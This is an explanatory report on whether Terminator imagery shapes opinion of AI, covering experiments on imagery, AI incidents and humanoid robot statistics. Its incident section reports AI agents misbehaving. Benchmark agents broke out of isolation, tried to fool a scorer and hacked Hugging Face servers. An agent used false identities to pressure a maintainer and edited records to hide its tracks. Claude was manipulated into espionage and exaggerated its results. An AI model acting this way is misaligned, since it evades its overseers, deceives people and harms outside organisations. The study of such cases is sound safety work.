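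A count of pictures could miss an article that mentions *The Terminator* repeatedly. If an editor illustrated the article with a photograph of OpenAI's offices, a coder would record a building. Researchers who want to know how often the film shapes AI news therefore need to code the text as well as the pictures.

One article also can't show how common the comparison was, or whether many people used the phrase "Skynet Day". The break-in would make a good subject for a new count, because many outlets covered it within a few days. Researchers could collect all the reports and record which mentioned the film and which showed a robot. Since no robot took part in the break-in, they wouldn't have to decide whether a robot picture suited the story.

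## Surveys and experiments on whether Terminator imagery changes opinion

Most Americans have seen at least one film about AI, so researchers can't easily compare them with people who haven't. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), only 19 per cent said they had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

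A film or picture could make people more afraid of AI, change the kind of danger they imagine, or change the policies they support. These effects can occur separately. Someone might think of a metal skeleton whenever a newspaper mentions AI but not be frightened, while someone who never thinks of one might want to ban autonomous weapons because software makes mistakes. Critics of the robot picture worry a good deal about the kind of danger people imagine, but most studies measure only fear or support for policies.

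### What viewing habits can show

A survey can find that people who watch a lot of science fiction have different opinions of AI even if the films had no effect on them. Suppose that young people watch more science fiction than older people and like AI more. Of 100 young people, 80 are heavy viewers, and 70 per cent support AI whatever they watch. Of 100 older people, 20 are heavy viewers, and 40 per cent support AI whatever they watch. Then 64 of the 100 heavy viewers support AI, compared with 46 of the 100 light viewers, and this 18-point gap exists only because more of the heavy viewers are young.

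Researchers can control for age by comparing people of the same age, but they can't control for traits they haven't measured. Brewer et al. surveyed the same people more than once to study news, science fiction and conversation. Repeated surveys can help show whether the viewing came before the change of opinion, but something else could still have caused both.

Random assignment solves this problem. If chance decides who sees a picture, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to ask about. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the picture is the likely cause.

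In surveys, science fiction viewers aren't consistently more hostile to AI. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI programs that generate images. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to believe the programs would take jobs. Other American surveys have linked science fiction viewing to support for gene editing and robotic space probes. People who like new technology may simply watch more films about it, including the frightening ones.

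Kelley and colleagues also describe a British survey in which Stephen Cave and colleagues asked people about eight common stories about AI. Most of the stories caused more concern than excitement. The survey shows how people react when asked about the stories, but not whether the stories had already affected their views of AI.

### Young and Carpenter's 1,000 Americans

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a study of science fiction and autonomous weapons in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. The study relied on what people remembered and reported, and did not show them any films or series.

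Young and Carpenter asked half the sample the film questions before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that films would be on their minds, and asked the other half the film questions afterwards. They also called the weapons "killer robots" for some people and used more neutral terms for others.

Neither change made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Asking the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers.

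Nobody assigned the devoted viewers to watch science fiction, so whatever led them to watch so much of it may also explain their greater opposition. The effect of question order is better evidence, since the researchers controlled the order. It suggests that reminding people of films they know well can strengthen their opposition. But it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance has more influence. Half the sample also listed their films just after thinking about armed robots, which may have influenced the films they remembered.

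Young and Carpenter concluded that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their experiment tested only the effect of reminding people of it. If *The Terminator* had made nearly everyone a little more wary of armed machines in the 1980s, reminding people of it decades later might change nothing. When people explained their opinions, they seldom mentioned science fiction and mostly gave moral or tactical reasons. This gives the conclusion some support, though people don't always know where their opinions came from.

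### The name "killer robots"

Carpenter had already tested the name in 2013, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons, was starting up. A writer at *Forbes* accused the campaign's supporters of using scare tactics. Carpenter pointed out on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that this criticism makes sense only if the name makes people more afraid.

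She put two questions to 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. The first asked how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read a version in dry military language about weapons, and half read one about "lethal robots". The second asked half of them about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and the other half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The wording made almost no difference to the answers.

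With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between them is about 6 percentage points, so the name could still have a small effect. Young and Carpenter later reported the same result after allowing for other influences. Their description is similar enough to Carpenter's that this may be a more detailed analysis of the same survey rather than independent evidence.

Carpenter's main results, also published on Duck of Minerva, show that opposition was high whatever the weapons were called. About 55 per cent of people opposed them, nearly 40 per cent strongly, and 53 per cent supported the campaign for a ban. One undecided person worried about "the terminator in real life", but only after mentioning too much room for error. Opposition was highest among serving members of the armed forces, who presumably had reasons for concern other than films, though a sample of 1,000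 Americans contains very few of them.

The test is also relevant to Kelsey Piper's concern that comparisons with *The Terminator* make people dismiss AI risk as silly. A commenter on Carpenter's blog similarly argued that the name would remind people of the Terminator and help opponents belittle the issue. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test whether the name frightened people or put them off, and that it seemed to do neither. This is some evidence against Piper's concern, but only for weapons that are plainly machines, since someone could take killer robots seriously and still dismiss the idea of a dangerous chatbot.

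For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events. Some campaigners chose to discuss the films, which suggests they didn't find them a burden. In February 2014, for example, the campaign's website published a piece by Mary Wareham called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", which Carpenter's article cites. Carpenter wrote in 2013 that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, they had always meant the campaign's name mainly to attract the media, and that it seemed to have worked.

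In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributes most of the science fiction comparisons to journalists and independent bloggers rather than to the campaign's organisations. She adds that, apart from any effect on public opinion, a joke about a film can relieve tension in a heated debate and remind people on opposite sides that they have something in common.

### A Terminator next to the text

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, directly tested the effect of Terminator pictures. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults. All of them read the same short definition of AI and were randomly assigned to also read a sentence about AI improving lives, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences or neither.

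The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see either no pictures or one of three sets. One set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri assistant, another showed two real robots with a friendly, roughly human appearance, and the third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

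The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. About 500 people saw each set, so the study would probably have detected an average shift of 0.2 points but could have missed a smaller one. The text had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the warning, though neither figure differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no extra sentence.

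The pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning and saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the speaker and the Siri logo. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what a picture implies about AI until a sentence with a similar message makes it clear.

The gap of 0.48 exaggerates the effect of the pictures, because the two groups also read different sentences. They were also the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people in each, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the extremes. But these were the combinations anyone would have expected to come first and last, which makes pure chance less likely. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the overall average it gives, 2.65, is higher than the average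 of any of the four text groups that made up the sample.

If the result is right, a picture of the Terminator may affect readers' support for AI more when it appears above an alarming article than above a cheerful one. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a robot's body from the effect of a famous film, since the people who saw the Terminator also saw Skynet's logo. Because it measured support for AI, it also can't show whether anyone felt afraid or began to imagine a robot attack.

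A whole story may change opinion more than a picture does. *It's the End of the World and They Know It (2018)* reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no sign that the fiction reduced trust in politics, although many people had assumed it would. Films about AI could likewise have effects that surveys about fear or funding don't measure.

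### Newer experiments with words

Experiments that vary only the picture beside an article about AI are hard to find, and several recent ones vary the wording instead. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which 862 people in Germany read a news-style article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions. Those who read a version stressing progress trusted AI more than those who read one stressing risks.

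In a second experiment, 868 people read another article and then talked to one of two chatbots. Kai had a human avatar and a warm manner, while InfoBot had a picture of a chip and gave concise, factual answers. Kai gave people a stronger sense of being with someone, but the chatbots differed in picture, name and manner, so the experiment can't isolate the picture's effect. Also, neither chatbot looked threatening.

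Two other 2026 experiments also focus on text. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested positive and negative articles about working with robots on 1,151 participants. In their experiment on anthropomorphic wording, Hou and colleagues asked people for their views of AI before and after reading.

Researchers could use the same before-and-after method for pictures. They could show everyone the same article about an AI agent that stole some files, but vary whether the picture was of a steel skeleton, a friendly white robot or a data centre. Afterwards they could ask how worried people were, what they thought the agent might do next, and what they thought the government should do. Answers to the second question would show whether the skeleton made people expect a physical attack.

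### What people imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none on technical courses, to study the kind of danger people imagine. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024–25.

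For many students, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. One who had never seen it said it influenced him anyway. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Only eight said the genre hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up unprompted.

Few of the students expected the films to come true. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated problems that could be real. They tended to place the worst futures 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and come to think better of AI.

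These interviews support the critics' claim that people get their mental picture of dangerous AI from the film, but not the stronger claim that people believe the picture. The support for the first claim is limited because the interviewers asked about robots and AI together. In one published exchange, the interviewer asks about a bad future "to which robots and artificial intelligence contribute". Someone asked only about AI might have imagined something other than a robot.

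The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films. Many had used chatbots, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Vicsek and Pinter compared two groups of only 30, so the difference could partly reflect who took part, but the students' use of AI is a plausible reason for it.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real dangers because they resemble film plots, which was Piper's concern. The students tended to place machine uprisings a century or two in the future, which fits this idea. But the interviews didn't test whether students who thought of the Terminator took present dangers less seriously than those who didn't.

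### Opinion on military AI

People's opinions about autonomous weapons change when they learn how well the weapons work. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment in which 999 Americans read about a commander choosing between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Participants were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but many changed their minds if it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling participants that military leaders would take responsibility for mistakes didn't increase support. If opposition came mainly from a mental picture of killer robots, a small difference in error rates probably wouldn't matter so much.

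*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of military uses in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. The six uses of AI ranged from advising on non-lethal matters to using lethal force without human control. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine did more by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but people didn't reject military AI in general.

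The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was beneficial, followed by how willing they were to see their country use force. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with smart toasters might matter more than fear of killer robots. That is a guess, because their survey can't show where people's general opinions of AI came from, and films could be one source.

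Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use. They suggest that some of these people may see a dangerous technology as one their country needs to have. If so, a frightening picture could make people more afraid of AI without making them more likely to support banning its military use.

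## Incident records: how AI systems have acted without bodies

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some journalists compared the break-in with Skynet. In July 2026, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and meant them to have no contact with the internet or with one another. Within four days, some of them were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

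### How the break-in spread

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. On 8 July one agent with an impossible task noticed it could leave messages in a shared store of software packages and asked for help. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

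The agents soon divided up the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others persuaded agents with little of their computing budget left to try risky experiments for the group. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and wrongly concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag they had cheated to get. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

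On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents sought other systems' attempts at the benchmark, which were stored on the site and might reveal how the scorer worked. The next day an agent gained control of a server. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI reports that they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data.

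METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal the answers. OpenAI also describes this interest, but puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. METR's account better explains why agents that already had their flags kept going. Its weakness is that the investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. Whatever their motive, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and they could have got full marks days earlier.

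People missed several chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team had seen them exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how serious this was. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, the day agents gained control of one of its research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

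### What a picture of one robot would get wrong

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated a good deal, but they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no authorisation, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A picture of one robot breaking down the company's door would wrongly suggest a single attacker with a single plan.

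The robot's usual glare would also be misleading, because it suggests anger, and the agent was trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. That doesn't make the attack harmless, since the agent still broke in.

Picturing the agents as robots would also hide how much they depended on other people's computers. Early on 12 July many of them, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them. OpenAI could have stopped the rest at any time if it had known what they were doing.

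### False identities and a maintainer who refused

The agents at Hugging Face mostly dealt with computers and each other. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents trying to act through people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of the 19 actions.

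In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose a change but a human maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. The agent also sent files to other people, and a member of the public who suspected a trap opened the code in a secure environment.

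AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour. None of the agents had escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

The case supports part of Toby Ord's argument, because an AI that could act only through text chose to work through a person, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It also shows how such a plan can fail. AISI found no resulting harm but warns that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert.

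Bad instructions may be part of the explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The Decoder reports another explanation, that a model trained on many hacking exercises, where only finishing the task earns a reward, may become single-minded whenever a task looks like one of them. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the same model would handle a company's email. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison, it is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

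### How persuasive AI can be in text

One maintainer's refusal is a single case, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in 18,978 online conversations. In the first of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

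AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it gives. AI sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to a human's speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People rated this slower version as more humanlike, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. The faster version was more persuasive despite seeming less human, which counts against the idea that a dangerous persuader needs to seem human. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

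In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Donating is a real action, but people gave up at most £1 for a good cause, so the result doesn't show that AI could persuade somebody to risk prison.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the first three experiments, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading would be a problem for an AI that needed loyal followers, but not for one that needed a maintainer to approve a single change. However, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, while a busy maintainer can ignore a stranger.

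### AI that hires people

An AI can also pay for physical work. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, invites AI agents to hire people for deliveries, photographs and other jobs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* quotes the site's slogan, "AI needs your body", which comes close to summarizing the no-body argument. But in *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, The Decoder suspected that the site was a joke.

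Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 job posts visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine came through channels designed for software, but people can use those channels too, so the figure doesn't establish that any AI hired on its own initiative. One account, called Clawdia, asked for an urgent delivery, and the researchers couldn't rule out that a person was behind it. Some posts sought help with fraud or impersonation. The typical pay was $25.

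There is much less evidence that the work got done. The 303 posts had drawn 50,953 applications, but the site listed only 37 jobs as completed, and 35 of those showed all their worker places as unfilled. One of the researchers did a job that required following an Instagram page and was never paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

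The site does show how easily people could work for an AI without knowing it. Nearly every post, including all 99 from the software channels, was labeled as coming from a human. A worker who collects a parcel for a client using one of those channels could be as unaware of who they work for as the typists in *Person of Interest*.

A shop in San Francisco is firmer evidence that AI can direct physical work. Andon Labs, the company behind it, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves while the agent handles prices and suppliers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna has also made mistakes with staff schedules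 and placed large, unnecessary orders.

People do Luna's physical work, so a photograph of it would show a shop assistant filling a shelf. But Luna depends on Andon Labs for money, and the company also legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. An AI acting against its owner's wishes would have to find another way to provide all this.

### Spies with an AI agent

AI can also do harm because its users want it to. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

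Human spies chose the targets, persuaded Claude to help by posing as security staff testing defences, and approved important steps such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the spies had to check its results. The sustained activity eventually exposed the operation.

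A drawing of a robot spy would leave out the people who gave the orders, which is the accountability problem Dihal and Duarte describe. It could also lead readers to think the AI turned against its makers of its own accord, when Claude acted against Anthropic's wishes only after its users lied to it about the purpose of the work.

### Sceptical readings of the record

AI companies could exaggerate such incidents for publicity, since they benefit when people believe their products are powerful. That is less likely for the break-in, which Hugging Face announced five days before OpenAI admitted its part. AISI also has less reason to exaggerate, because it is a public body with no models to sell. Exaggeration is harder to rule out in the espionage report, because Anthropic names none of the victims and uses the case to argue that Claude is crucial for defence. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's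 estimate of how much the AI did.

Others see the Hugging Face case mainly as a security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings and gaps in monitoring. OpenAI largely accepts this, and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Better monitoring might well have prevented the attack, but weak monitoring doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined in.

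The test conditions matter more, because OpenAI and AISI had both switched off protections that ordinary customers' systems have. OpenAI later repeated the benchmark with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is OpenAI's own measurement, but it suggests that these cases are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

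None of the agents was trying to take over the world. The agents at Hugging Face did collect passwords and administrator rights, as people who worry about instrumental convergence would expect, but only to get a better score. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question.

These incidents also can't show that robots will never matter. The agents attacked servers and wrote to programmers because both were within reach and seemed useful for the task. If a similar agent had access to a warehouse of connected robots, it might use them too.

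## Humanoid robots and armed machines in use: does the robot picture fit better now?

The software agents that attacked Hugging Face had no robots to use. Future agents might, because manufacturers, nearly all of them Chinese, shipped between 19,000 and 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. Armies have adopted drones and targeting software, which look nothing like the Terminator.

### How many humanoid robots there are

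The research firm IDC estimates that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots worldwide in those six months (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, and Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Two Chinese groups give higher figures for China alone. An industry body claims more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026), and another group says over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

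One simple check is to divide a company's shipments by its share of the market, which should give the total. Global Times credits Counterpoint with the figures for AgiBot, the largest maker, which shipped 9,700 robots and had 43.1 per cent of the market:

9,700 ÷ 0.431 ≈ 22,500

This matches Counterpoint's total. The other two firms' figures pass the same test, which shows only that each firm did its arithmetic correctly. Subtracting the two biggest makers from each total is more revealing.

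| Who counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | about 22,500 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,800 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

IDC counted fewer robots from the two leaders than Counterpoint did, but about twice as many from everyone else. The firms probably disagree about which small makers, or which kinds of machine, to include. The Chinese figure of 40,000 is harder to explain. If Counterpoint is right about AgiBot and Unitree, other Chinese companies would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots, about four times as many as Counterpoint found. The industry body didn't disclose how it counted (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

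Definitions could account for some of the difference. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports that IDC's humanoids typically have a torso, a head and two arms, and that some roll on wheels. Smart Analytics Global also includes AgiBot's wheeled models, according to humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*. ISO's draft definition requires a humanoid to look and move like a human, which might exclude many of these. Size varies too, and only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size (CGTN, 2026).

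Companies can also count a robot when they build it, ship it or sell it. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to the prospectus 廖 cites. These figures differ by at most about 9 per cent, so the choice can't explain the gap between 22,000 and 40,000 robots.

Estimates for 2025 range from the research firm Omdia's figure of about 13,000 humanoid robots, reported in Fortune (2026), to Bank of America's 20,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* falls in between. The firm counted over 38,000 more in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, customers received about 54,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 through September 2026, though some of these must have broken or gone into storage.

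Factories have about 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics page *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). That is more than 90 for every humanoid. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes most industrial robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines built for a single purpose, so a typical robot at work is an arm bolted to the floor.

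### Dancers, trainees and factory hands

In the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent of the humanoids Counterpoint counted went to entertainment, research or data production. Another 19 per cent went to services such as guiding visitors, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics. With a total of 22,500, manufacturing, warehouses and logistics would together account for about 4,000 robots.

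Data production means making examples for a robot's AI model to learn from. Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a training centre in southern China with more than 100 humanoids. Trainers wearing headsets steer some of them through tasks such as sorting crates, packing noodles and making coffee. A novice may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. These robots can handle crates all day without doing any work for a customer. They also lack the autonomy ISO requires of a robot while a trainer is steering them.

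IDC's figures are similar to Counterpoint's. About 69 per cent of the humanoids it counted went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global, however, classes more than 70 per cent as "industrial and commercial". The categories may overlap, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. Reading "industrial and commercial" as factory work would be a mistake, because Counterpoint's shares for services, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37 per cent.

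Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg he thinks only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 did real work, while most of the rest provided entertainment, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. Zhou has a commercial interest in this view because LinkerBot makes robot hands. According to iDNES.cz's *Čínský Linkerbot míří na valuaci 6 miliard dolarů, sází na robotické ruce*, he says many customers attach those hands to robot arms they already own instead of buying a whole humanoid. Still, IDC's figures support his estimate, because if 83.8 per cent of its 18,000 robots for 2025 went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres, only about 2,900 went elsewhere.

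Some humanoid robots already work in factories. Xataka reports that eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock for six days beside a tablet production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, where they loaded, moved and sorted devices. At the battery maker CATL, a Galbot robot handles materials and can carry 50 kilograms with its two arms. Tesla has sent about 1,000 Optimus robots to its own factories. But even after the third quarter, Counterpoint's associate director described factory and warehouse deployments as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

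Orders for entertainment robots are larger. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, including one that demonstrates a tea ceremony. A photograph of that robot would accurately show a humanoid at work, but few editors would use it to illustrate an article about AI catastrophe.

Robots are further behind in homes. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes their performance in real-life settings as limited, despite their fluid dancing. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years. Smaller machines may arrive sooner. Global Times reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT has made 10,000 "personal robots" priced from about $3,000, but a low price doesn't show that they can do housework.

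### What stops them doing more

A robot that performs a task once in front of a camera may be useless to a factory that needs it done all day. If a robot attempts a task 500 times a day and succeeds 99 times out of 100, it will fail about five times a day, and a person will have to stay nearby to deal with each failure. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* calls this kind of repetition a major obstacle, especially in dusty factories and greasy kitchens. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, complained that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working".

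A walking robot has to carry its own battery, which limits how long it can work, while an arm bolted to the floor can stay plugged in. The six days at Longcheer were probably possible only because the robots could recharge, change batteries or take turns. They show that a group of robots can cover a shift, but not that one robot can run for a week.

Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human ones in dexterity. In iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*, Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey warns that robots without skilful hands can do little more than push carts or move large objects. Both can be right, since the best hands don't help cheaper robots that have pincers. A good hand also needs a model that can control it, which is why the training centres exist.

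None of the shipment counts covers injuries. Robots can kill people without having any goals. In 1979 a robot arm at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams, who was fetching parts. To find out whether humanoids are more dangerous than fixed arms, researchers would need the number of injuries per hour of operation, because a robot that is switched off for most of the year will injure few people even if it is dangerous to be near when running. They would also need to look beyond workplace reports, which cover injuries to employees and would miss a child hurt by a falling humanoid at a theme park.

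### Drones, target lists and humanoid soldiers

Small flying drones do much of the killing in the war in Ukraine. Pilots steer most of them by watching a video feed, though some can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight. Both sides also use uncrewed ground vehicles, mainly to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, and have fitted some with guns. These robots and remote-controlled machines have bodies and can terrify the people they are used against, but they have propellers, wheels or tracks instead of the legs and skull of the robot in pictures of dangerous AI.

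A humanoid soldier would have to be better than these machines at something. Its obvious advantage is that it could use the doors, stairs, vehicles and rifles people built for human bodies. But a drone can fly over walls and through windows. A humanoid also has to keep its balance on rubble, and standing upright makes it easier for an enemy to see. The average humanoid costs just under $30,000 by IDC's figures, before weapons or armor, so an army would probably need a good reason to send one on a mission it didn't expect the machine to survive.

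The evidence for military humanoids mostly concerns plans. According to a Xataka headline, humanoid robots are beginning to enter US military plans, and a robot called Alex is among the first candidates. Reuters found that China's military researchers have explored robotics and AI for future weapons, a broad category that could include humanoids. Neither report describes a humanoid in combat. An army might first use one to carry loads or search a building, and a photograph could easily make that work look more warlike than it is.

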